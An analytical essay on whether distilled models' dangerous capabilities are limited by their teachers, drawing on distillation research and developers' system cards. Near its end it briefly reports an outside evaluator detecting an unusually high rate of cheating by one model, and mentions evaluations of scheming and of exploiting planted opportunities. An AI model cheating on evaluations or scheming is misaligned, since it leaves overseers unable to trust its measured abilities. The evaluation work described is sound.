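# Whether a distilled model's dangerous capabilities are limited by its teacher's

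## Distillation and what it means for a teacher to limit its student

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and the motive is usually cost, because a small model that has learned from a large language model can do much of the same work faster and for less money. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work in which Rich Caruana and collaborators compressed a large group of models into a single small one.

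AI companies now release models in families. Each family has a flagship, the company's most capable model at the time, and cheaper models, some of which learned from a larger model by distillation. When developers test a smaller model less than the flagship, they rely on reasoning similar to the teacher bound, the claim that a distilled model (the student) is no more capable than the model it learned from (the teacher). Whether this claim is true matters most for skills that could contribute to severe harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into computer networks. To judge it, we need to know what passes from teacher to student, and what "no more capable" means for models that have many different skills.

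### What a student learns from

For each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An image classifier likewise assigns a probability to every label in a list. The probabilities of the wrong options carry information. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. A student trained on the teacher's whole list of probabilities learns which mistakes are nearly reasonable, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

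These small probabilities are often so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them with a setting called the temperature, T. The network computes a raw score zᵢ (a logit) for each option i, and turns the scores into probabilities like this:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the logits are 5 for the BMW, 2 for the garbage truck and −1 for the carrot. At the ordinary setting of T = 1 the probabilities come out at about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At T = 5 they are 54%, 30% and 16%. The order is the same, but the student now gets a much stronger signal about the runners-up. Its training loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is a weighted sum:

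L = α · H(y, p(1)) + (1 − α) · T² · KL(q(T) ‖ p(T))

Here p(1) is the student's probabilities at temperature 1, and p(T) and q(T) are the student's and the teacher's at temperature T. H(y, p(1)) is the cross-entropy with the true label y, which is large when the student gives the right answer a low probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ), which is zero when the student's and teacher's probabilities match exactly. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy too, which differs only by a constant that does not depend on the student. The factor T² compensates for the weaker gradients at high temperature. The best results generally came with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the teacher's probabilities.

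On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match the large one. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected one bias setting in the trained student, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like. So a student can learn a skill that none of its training examples shows, and removing hazardous material from its data may not stop it from learning hazardous skills from its teacher.

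Matching a teacher's probabilities requires access to them, and outsiders who use a commercial model often see only its text. Text is enough for a simpler kind of distillation, in which the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them token by token, as it would with human writing. The weakness is that the student trains only on the teacher's text, but in use it must continue from its own earlier words, including its mistakes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a worst-case result from imitation learning in which an error rate of ε in situations the expert encounters can lead to a total error that grows with ε times the square of the number of steps.

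On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers and the teacher score them. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, developed a general version that allows several measures of disagreement. A common choice is the reverse divergence, with the student's probabilities p placed first. Training then minimises

E over y ~ p of [ (1/N) Σₙ KL( p(· | cₙ) ‖ q(· | cₙ) ) ]

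where y is an answer of N tokens that the student has sampled, and cₙ is the prompt together with the student's own text before token n. In practice the teacher may score only the token the student actually chose. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the resulting training signal as log q − log p for that token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher would have given it 0.02, the signal is about −3 and training suppresses the token. If the student gave it 0.3 and the teacher 0.6, the signal is about +0.7 and training reinforces it. The reverse divergence punishes a student for writing what the teacher finds unlikely, but it does not punish it for dropping alternatives that the teacher would have considered.

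Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that whether the student or the teacher writes the text is a separate choice from whether to use forward or reverse divergence. They varied the two independently while distilling 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter ones. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. The direction of the divergence mattered more, with accuracy ranging from 71% to 73% across all settings for forward divergence and from 35% to 72% for reverse divergence. Agarwal and colleagues had found large gains from student-written text with older and smaller students, so the advantage probably depends on the setup. Knowing that a developer used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text, is therefore little help in judging how close the student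 came to its teacher.

Apart from the true-label term, these objectives are all best satisfied when the student copies the teacher perfectly. Nothing in them rewards doing better than the teacher, hence the intuition that the teacher limits the student. But perfect copying is only the target of training, and a student that misses it can end up either worse or better than the teacher. Hinton and colleagues noted that a small model typically cannot match the teacher's probabilities exactly, and that it helps if its errors lean towards the correct answer. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained students that outperformed teachers of the same size.

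### Dangerous-capability tests and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests skills that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework tracks biological and chemical skills, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets capability thresholds for each. A model that reaches the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity needs strong safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level in any of the three areas needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in its counterpart, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in May 2026, so an older model may have been judged by an older definition.

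Developers publish the test results in a system card when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model, covers tasks such as planning how to acquire, design and synthesise a virus. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several versions of the model, including a "helpful-only" version without harmlessness safeguards, because a refusal can look like an inability. It reported the highest score of any version as an estimate of the most the model can do. Bringing out a model's best performance, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or extra training, is called elicitation. If testers don't do this well for both student and teacher, a comparison may only show which model's abilities they elicited better.

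### Three strengths of the teacher bound

Let C(d, b) be the best score a model can reach in domain d with inference budget b, where the budget is what the model may spend while working on a task: tokens of reasoning, number of attempts, time with tools. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, for instance, each model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. The teacher bound is then

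C_student(d, b) ≤ C_teacher(d, b)

The claim compares student and teacher at the same inference budget b, so it doesn't cover a student given ten times its teacher's budget. The unit of b also matters. A small model produces more tokens per dollar, so a bound that holds at equal token counts can fail at equal cost.

How strong the claim is depends on where it has to hold.

- **On every task.** For each single problem, the student's chance of success is no higher than the teacher's. This is hard to believe of any real pair of models, because two models seldom fail on exactly the same problems.
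- **In every domain.** The student may win on individual problems, but its score for biology as a whole, or for cybersecurity as a whole, never exceeds the teacher's.
- **On average.** Only the mean over all domains has to be lower, and the student may be ahead in some of them.

If the tasks and weights stay the same, the task-level bound implies the domain-level bound, which implies the average bound, but neither implication holds in reverse. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) documents a pair in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters taught one with 8 billion. The teacher averaged 66.4 over five general benchmarks and the student averaged 51.5. The student also scored lower on every benchmark, by 10 to 22 points, which supports more than the average bound. It does not establish the task-level bound, because each benchmark score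 is an average over many questions. None of the five benchmarks measures a dangerous capability.

A safety decision needs the domain-level bound for every domain that has a threshold, because a model can cross one threshold while staying below all the others. For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a finding that a low biology score would not have changed.

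An average can mislead. In a hypothetical case, a developer tests its flagship model in three domains and then distils a student from it. The threshold score is 52 for cybersecurity and well above 70 for the other two domains.

| | Biology | AI research | Cybersecurity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Student | 60 | 50 | 55 | 55 |

The student is weaker on average, 55 against 60, and trails by ten points in two of the three domains, but only the student crosses a threshold. A developer who relied on the averages would release it with safeguards suited to the flagship, which would be too weak for its cybersecurity capabilities. Reweighting the average is a poor remedy because cybersecurity would have to count for more than two thirds of the total before the student scored higher than the flagship.

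An inversion (a test on which the smaller model scores above the larger one) is not always dangerous. With a cybersecurity threshold of 70, the student's score of 55 would break the domain-level bound but would not change its safeguards. The developer ultimately needs to know whether the student is below the threshold. It can establish this by measuring the student directly, or by showing that the teacher is below the threshold and the student is no better than the teacher. If the teacher is above the threshold, the bound cannot show that the student is below it, but the developer can still give the student the teacher's safeguards.

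Unlike a score of 52, real thresholds describe what someone could do with the model, and test scores are only evidence about that. A domain also covers more than one skill. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it can automate either whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A student could have a lower combined cybersecurity score than its teacher but be better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and meeting that condition alone would be enough to reach High. The domains in the bound therefore have to be at least as narrow as the conditions in the threshold.

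### Teacher, flagship or older flagship

The example assumed that the flagship was the teacher, but often nobody outside the company knows whether it was. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among Sonnet 5's training material, which could include teacher-written text, but it does not say which models wrote the data or how much they wrote. A student may therefore be compared with its actual teacher, with the current flagship of its family, or with an older flagship whose risks the developer has already examined, and these comparisons can give different results.

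Whether distillation itself sets a limit depends only on how a student compares with its actual teacher, but "the teacher" can be ambiguous. In a speech-recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the teacher was the averaged output of ten networks. The ensemble classified 61.1% of audio frames correctly, the student 60.8%, and a single network of the same design as the ten 58.9%. The student therefore stayed within the limit if the teacher is the ensemble, but exceeded it if the teacher is a typical member. Developers also merge several specialist teachers into one student, as Song and Zheng describe. The natural limit is then the best teacher's performance in each domain, and a student could stay within that limit in every domain while having a higher average across domains than any of its teachers.

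Developers can usually compare a student with their current flagship. If the flagship did not teach the student, the imitation argument gives no reason to expect the student to stay below it, so the comparison is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. An older flagship has a longer safety record, but training methods improve, and a newer, smaller model may have overtaken it in places. On Novel Compiler, one of Anthropic's AI-research tests, Sonnet 5 overtook Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model from the Opus class that Anthropic ranks above Sonnet. Sonnet 5 passed 76.1% of the complex cases, compared with 70.4% for Opus 4.7 and 85.3% for Claude Mythos 5, which defined Anthropic's capability frontier at the time. Sonnet 5 was behind both models on the other four tests that Anthropic reported alongside Novel Compiler.

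## How developers use a larger model's results to test a smaller one less

Anthropic used comparisons like these to decide how much testing Sonnet 5 needed. Its reasoning about automated AI research, in the system card of 30 June 2026, is a plain example of one model's results standing in for another's:

1. Anthropic had already judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold. It saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it could attribute to AI, and Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones.
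2. Sonnet 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated AI-research test.
3. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 was below the threshold too, and wrote that its analysis of Mythos 5 "bounds the case for Sonnet 5".

The evidence about the two models was of different kinds. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 partly by whether it could take over the work of Anthropic's own staff. It ranked Sonnet 5 by automated scores, and did not run a new internal survey or work out where Sonnet 5 stood on its index of general capability. Let A(m) be a model's automated score in some domain, and H(m) what a slower study involving people would find about its ability there. The argument then runs

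A(small) < A(large) and H(large) < threshold, therefore H(small) < threshold

This follows only if a model that trails on A cannot lead on H by enough to reach the threshold. Some error in the ranking is harmless when the larger model is far below the threshold, but the ranking has to be nearly exact when that model is just below it.

By mid-2026, recent frontier models had passed the highest marks, equivalent to as much as 40 hours of skilled human work, on all but one of these automated tests. Anthropic had therefore stopped using the tests to decide whether a frontier model crosses the threshold. It kept them for Sonnet 5 because several have no maximum score and can still show which of two models performs better.

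In biology, Anthropic ran five automated tests on Sonnet 5 and omitted the studies that need human participants. These include expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Anthropic also did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons. Its stated reason was that Sonnet 5 "does not push the capability frontier". For novel weapons, however, Anthropic carried over its conclusion from Claude Opus 4.8, which it found broadly comparable to Sonnet 5, rather than from Mythos 5. That finding supports the conclusion less strongly than a finding that Sonnet 5 was no more capable would have, and Sonnet 5 did beat Opus 4.8 in most conditions of a test of predicting whether modified virus shells assemble.

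### The rule on publishing a risk analysis

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allows this approach. According to Anthropic's summary, a new model needs a published risk analysis if it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly. A model less capable than the best one already analysed does not need this analysis, although Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release and may voluntarily add a fuller analysis.

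The rule governs what Anthropic must publish, not which tests it must run. Anthropic separately allows itself to skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier. But the rule and this practice depend on a similar comparison, so a model that ranks below the frontier can get fewer tests and no new risk analysis.

Whether a model needs a new analysis depends on how Anthropic defines "more capable". In the earlier hypothetical case, the student trailed the flagship on average but was the only one to cross a threshold, in cybersecurity. Such a model might need a new analysis if Anthropic judged each domain separately, but not if it judged capability overall. A series of small improvements could also avoid triggering a new analysis. If a short comparison in a system card counts as a public analysis of a model's risks, each release can become the baseline for the next, and none has to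 be significantly more capable than the one before.

### Inheriting a clearance and inheriting safeguards

A clearance is a finding that a model is below a capability threshold in a particular domain. A smaller model can inherit a larger model's clearance only if it is no more capable in that domain, or if its extra capability is too small to reach the threshold. Inheriting the larger model's safeguards only requires that they be strong enough for the smaller model. Suppose the threshold is 52, the flagship scores 60, and its safeguards are strong enough for any model that scores up to 80. A smaller sibling that scores 65 is more capable than the flagship, but the flagship's safeguards are still strong enough for it.

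Sonnet 5 inherited a clearance on automated AI research and precautions on known biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold concerns significant help to people with basic technical training, and Anthropic thought it hard to be sure whether any recent model passes it. Anthropic treated Sonnet 5 as though it did, as it had treated earlier models, and applied the same kinds of protection, including classifiers that screen conversations in real time and security against theft of the model's weights. Those protections would already be in place if Sonnet 5 turned out to be somewhat better at providing such help than Anthropic believed.

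In cybersecurity, Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which it considers more capable than Sonnet 5. By default, the classifiers block exploit development but allow users to look for vulnerabilities. This choice still assumes an upper limit on Sonnet 5's abilities, because safeguards suited to Opus 4.8 might be too weak for a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5. But the limit is loose, because Sonnet 5 would have to be much more capable than Opus 4.8 before the safeguards were too weak for it.

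Safeguards carried over from a larger model also have to work on the smaller one. Classifiers that use a model's internal activations must be fitted to each model, and two models from the same family may refuse different requests. Anthropic tested part of this directly by running Sonnet 5 with its default protections on, and the model scored zero on three of the cybersecurity tests.

If a developer wrongly applies a larger model's clearance to a smaller one, it releases a dangerous model without the protections it needs. If it instead adds safeguards that the smaller model did not need, the result is mostly extra expense, delays and refusals that annoy legitimate users.

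Anthropic wanted to know whether it could release Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, under its AI Safety Level 2 Standard. It could not rely on its newest larger models to justify this, because it had released both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under Level 3, which requires stricter safeguards. Because Haiku 4.5 belonged to a smaller class of model, Anthropic used automated "rule-out" tests in biology and autonomy, which are meant to confirm that a model does not need the higher level. Haiku 4.5 stayed well below the Level 3 thresholds and performed much like Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model that already had Level 2 safeguards.

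Anthropic used Haiku 4.5's size to decide how to test it, then chose its safeguards based on its own scores. This is sounder than basing the safeguards on a larger model's results, because the scores would have shown an unexpected strength in any of the tested skills. It also made those scores more important, because Haiku 4.5 would have lacked the stronger protections of the larger Claude models if the automated tests had missed a dangerous capability.

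### OpenAI's smaller models

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, focused on two models, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, and put evaluations of the others in an appendix. OpenAI gave its smaller models more attention a year later. The GPT-5.6 family of July 2026 consists of Sol (the flagship), Terra (a cheaper model) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three High in biology and cybersecurity and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI had never before rated the smaller members of a family High in any category.

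OpenAI tested the smaller models directly for the High level. Terra and Luna, for example, both passed the High mark on a set of hacking challenges, so their rating did not depend on Sol's. OpenAI then gave them safeguards adapted to their capabilities and measured separately how reliably each model refused dangerous requests.

To rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI ran Sol through VulnLMP, an open-ended test in which a model looks for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. Sol worked for days at a time, pursued many leads in parallel and had a large computing budget. It found credible memory-safety flaws but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI did not report a similar run for Terra or Luna. It states openly that it applied Sol's result to them because they are smaller and less capable on proxy tests such as the hacking challenges.

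The hacking challenges are an imperfect proxy for VulnLMP because they have known solutions, whereas Sol's main weakness on VulnLMP was judging which leads deserved more work. Sol also scored 96.7% on the challenges, which is too close to the maximum to show much about how far ahead it is. But other evidence supports the ranking. OpenAI compared the family on three more cybersecurity benchmarks, and on one of them, which tests turning known flaws into working exploits, Terra performed roughly like GPT-5.5 and Luna like GPT-5.4. OpenAI had rated both older models High but not Critical. Together these results make it unlikely that Terra or Luna is Critical when Sol is not, at least with similar computing budgets. They are weaker evidence about an attacker who spends the savings from Luna's lower price on many more attempts.

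The published evidence for the biological clearance is weaker. OpenAI reported results on its three Critical-level biology tests only for Sol, yet concluded that none of the three models needed Critical treatment. Terra scored higher than Sol on one of the four High-level biology tests when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI suspects this test is saturated. If so, the difference is unimportant, but the test is also poor evidence that Sol is the stronger model.

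Sol was also the model that outside organisations evaluated. SecureBio tested its biology skills, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute its hacking, Apollo Research its tendency to scheme, and METR its ability to complete long software tasks. METR did not consider its main measurement robust because it detected an unusually high rate of cheating, but it judged from other evidence that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. A developer that applies a conclusion like this to smaller models should include the uncertainty.

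OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026 and reported its safety results in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's cybersecurity results can't be used to clear Terra, because Astra meets the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of Astra explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can therefore determine whether Terra is also Critical only by testing it. Alternatively, OpenAI can give Terra the protections it built for Astra, which would make the question much less pressing.

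OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that Terra performs on par with Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer tasks, at a tenth of the price per token. The benchmark doesn't measure hacking, but equal scores on long practical tasks are a reason not to assume that Terra trails Astra in every domain. The addendum does cover one test related to hacking, but that test measures whether Terra declines to exploit a planted opportunity during difficult exploit-writing problems, not how well it could attack a system if it tried.

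### The case for testing less

Studies with human participants are slow, and few people are qualified to take part. The human baseline for SecureBio's virology test came from 36 experts. Dyno Therapeutics, which works with Anthropic on biology tests, has tested 57 specialists on its RNA-design challenge since 2018. Developers also release models in quick succession. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5 24 days after the one for Sonnet 5, so a one-month uplift trial of Sonnet 5 that began on its release would still have been running. Experts who spend that month testing a mid-priced model also have less time for the flagship, which is usually more dangerous.

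In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says it may skip such studies when they are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is a sensible standard, since a test is worth running only if some possible result would lead the developer to act differently. The omission is easy to defend for known biological weapons, because Anthropic already assumed that Sonnet 5 could give significant help with them and had protections in place. A trial that confirmed this would have changed little.

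The standard gives less support for skipping a trial on novel weapons, because Anthropic had concluded that Sonnet 5 was below that threshold and a surprising result could have overturned the conclusion. Skipping a study is riskier when the developer is relying on a conclusion that the model is below a threshold than when it has already put strong safeguards in place.

### When the ranking itself is in doubt

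It became hard to establish that the new model was behind the frontier with Opus 5, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests and slightly better on some. Anthropic still limited its biology testing to automated assessments because it judged that Opus 5 did not push the frontier beyond Mythos 5.

It based this judgement on how the two models worked. Opus 5 tended to get stuck checking its own results and to over-engineer details that made little difference. In one experiment, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 ran twice, at different effort settings. One run produced 17 unranked designs after giving up on distinguishing the two proteins, and the other produced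 nothing.

Three runs of one task are weak evidence that Mythos 5 is the better research assistant, especially with an early version of the model, though Anthropic may well be right. Better instructions might also fix Opus 5's habit of excessive checking, and Anthropic itself says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is a "challenging and error-prone process". An uplift trial would have shown whether skilled people can overcome this habit, but Anthropic skipped the trial partly because it assumed that the habit limits the model in practice.

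If automated scores can make Opus 5 look as strong as Mythos 5 when Anthropic believes it is weaker, they can presumably also make a model such as Sonnet 5 look weaker than it is. A small model might score lower than a larger one on automated tests but help a person more, because it answers faster or explains more clearly. The most direct way to find such a model is to run human studies, which developers omit for models behind the frontier, so the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance.

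Anthropic was more cautious about AI research than about biology. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's general capability index and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic had carried over the Mythos 5 conclusion to Sonnet 5, but for Opus 5 it reassessed whether the model could replace its researchers, after using it extensively in daily work, and whether the pace of its progress had jumped. It still ran no human studies in biology.

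Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5 to assess alignment risk, the danger that a model itself takes harmful actions its users did not intend. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable generally available model, while access to Mythos 5 was restricted. The choice makes sense because a model's risk depends on how widely people use it as well as on what it can do, so a finding about a restricted model is weak evidence about the effects of a wide release. Besides comparing capabilities, Anthropic had to find that Opus 5 behaved no more worryingly than Fable 5, since a weaker model can behave worse. Sonnet 5, for instance, was less aligned than Anthropic's recent Opus and Mythos models.

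### What developers disclose about training

Anthropic and OpenAI base these arguments on test scores and, in some cases, on model size. Neither company argues that a smaller model must be weaker because it learned from a larger one, and outsiders could not make that argument from the companies' descriptions of training.

Anthropic describes the training data of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in the same words, which mention synthetic data from other, unnamed models. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic listed web pages, data from third parties and paid contractors, conversations users had agreed to share, and data it generated internally. The internally generated data could include text by a larger Claude model, but Anthropic did not say so.

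OpenAI gives one description of training for the whole GPT-5.6 family. The data came from the public internet, partners, users, trainers and researchers, and the models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI names no teacher and does not explain how Terra's or Luna's training differed from Sol's. It published GPT-6.1 Terra's results as an addendum to Astra's card, but that doesn't mean Astra taught GPT-6.1 Terra.

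Calling any of these models a student of its flagship is therefore a guess, since distillation may have played a part in all of them or in none. If a developer named the teacher, outsiders could check whether the developer had chosen the right model for comparison.

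## What a smaller student usually loses

The best argument for the teacher bound depends more on the student's size than on its teacher. A model stores knowledge in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so a student with fewer parameters has less room for knowledge, however much its teacher stores.

### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up facts whose information content they could calculate. The models stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data, which has no patterns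 to exploit, and found that GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. In both studies, storage grew in proportion to model size.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test with invented biographies, each containing about 47.6 bits besides the person's name. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could store about 2.9 billion of these biographies, and one with 8 billion could store about 340 million.

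These figures limit a model's total knowledge but don't set a separate limit for each subject. A million records of that size would take up about 24 million parameters, or 0.3% of the 8-billion-parameter model. A small student therefore has room for almost any single specialty, including a dangerous one, if its training concentrates on it. Limited storage is a good reason to expect a student to know less than its teacher on average, but a weaker reason to expect this in every domain.

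### Why rare facts go first

A small model can't retain everything in the general text it is trained on, and it mostly loses what the text seldom mentions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tier includes the capital of Norway, and the hardest includes the body of water that the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into. Among 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score.

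A tenfold increase in model size added about 7 points in the easiest tier, 30 in the fourth and 2 in the hardest. Nearly all models get the most common facts right and the most obscure ones wrong, so a small model loses most on the facts in between.

Li partly built this pattern into the test by assigning questions to tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them. Li also dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model answered them correctly and a larger one didn't. The test therefore can't show whether small models sometimes know individual facts that larger ones don't. But other results support the link between how rare a fact is and how often models recall it. On average, models could identify computer scientists with fewer than 100 citations 7% of the time, and those with at least 10,000 citations 59% of the time.

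How well a model recalls a fact depends on how often the text states that fact, not on how famous its subject is. For the most prominent places and institutions in the test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention when it opened.

Newer models were no better at recall than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. A new small model is therefore much more likely to have overtaken an old flagship in reasoning than in recall.

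A model can be cheap to run and still be large. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In these models, the total number of parameters predicted factual recall better than the number used per token. A version that is cheaper because it uses fewer parameters per token may still hold nearly as many facts as the flagship. This may be one reason models sold as "Flash" versions usually scored close to their "Pro" counterparts.

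### Factual recall in large and small siblings

OpenAI released o3, a large reasoning model, and the smaller o4-mini together in April 2025. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports accuracies of 59% for o3 and 36% for o4-mini on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly known facts about people. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 scored 49% and o4-mini 20%. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse on PersonQA because smaller models "have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more".

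Two of Anthropic's 2026 models show a similar gap. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5% on Li's questions and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 68.2%. If both models followed the trend for models of known size, Fable 5 would have about six times as many parameters as Sonnet 5, but each size estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

Some of the gap may reflect how often each model refuses to answer, since Li counts a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, below Sonnet 5, although Anthropic ranks the Opus class above Sonnet. Li attributes the low scores of recent Opus models largely to frequent refusals. In an earlier case, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15%. Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower overall.

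The scoring rule can even change which sibling model ranks first. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that measures both recall and whether a model recognises what it doesn't know. In the November 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' updated version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 66%, but Opus 5.5 led by 48 to 46 on the score that deducts points for wrong answers. For misuse, plain accuracy is probably more relevant if the user can check answers, and the penalised score if a wrong answer would waste months of work.

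### When the student is too small for its teacher

Besides forgetting facts, a small student may be unable to reproduce its teacher's behavior. Improving the teacher then helps only up to a point, after which a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) examines it using teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. As the teachers improved, the students' probabilities always ended up further from the teachers'.

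A simplified version of one of their mathematical examples shows how a better teacher can make a student worse. Suppose the correct answer is a mixture of three patterns with strengths 2, 2 and 1. Each model's overall strength, the square root of the sum of the squares of its pattern strengths, can be at most 2, and the student can represent only the first pattern.

- **A limited teacher** also represents only the first pattern. It gives that pattern a strength of 2, and the student copies it exactly. Both are at a distance of 2.24 from the correct mixture.
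- **A better teacher** represents all three patterns, but has to scale them down to 1.33, 1.33 and 0.67 to stay within the limit. Its own distance falls to 1. The student copies 1.33 for the one pattern it can represent, and its distance rises to 2.33.

The better teacher's compromise works only for a model with all three patterns. In the language-model experiments, a student with 198 million parameters matched its teachers least well where they were most confident. The teachers may have memorised continuations that the student lacked the capacity to store, but Busbridge and colleagues did not test that explanation.

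The capacity gap keeps a small student well below a very strong teacher, which supports the view that the teacher's capabilities limit the student's. It also gives developers a reason not to use the flagship model as the teacher. They can use a mid-sized model instead, or distil in stages through models of intermediate size, so the flagship teaches the final student only indirectly, if at all.

### What scaling laws predict about the student

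Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula to their results. It predicts the student's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of real text, so lower is better:

L_S = L_T + g · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants. A larger student or more data shrinks the term in brackets, with diminishing returns.

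The multiplier g is also positive. It depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would reach if trained on ordinary text instead, and it grows as the teacher improves. So a better teacher lowers the formula's first term but raises the second, and the capacity gap begins where the increase outweighs the decrease. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so two teachers of different sizes with the same loss should produce equally good students.

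The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%. It adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss, so it predicts that a student never beats its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues report that some students did, but these were larger than their teachers and had limited distillation data. With enough data, they fell back to their teachers' level. Commercial students are normally smaller than their teachers, so these experiments support the bound in the usual case.

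They support it only on average, because loss combines every kind of text in one number. A student with a higher overall loss than its teacher could still be better at predicting computer code. The models learned from general web text and performed close to chance on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, so the experiments can't show how distillation affects reasoning. The students also learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to apply to students that learn from teacher-written text, but they did not test this.

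Their results also suggest that a student's own size, rather than its teacher, sets the ultimate limit. With unlimited data, a model of a given size should reach the same lowest loss through ordinary training as through distillation from the best possible teacher, and a higher loss with any other teacher. A student held back by a poor teacher could therefore improve by also training on ordinary text.

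### What a teacher adds to the training data

How much a student gains from its teacher also depends on what else it can learn from. Liu and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the student learns directly from a dataset of instructions and good responses. They first trained the 70-billion-parameter teacher on the same examples as its students, so that it had no extra instruction data. With 10,000 examples, students scored up to 5 points higher with distillation. With all 939,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter student did no better with distillation than without it.

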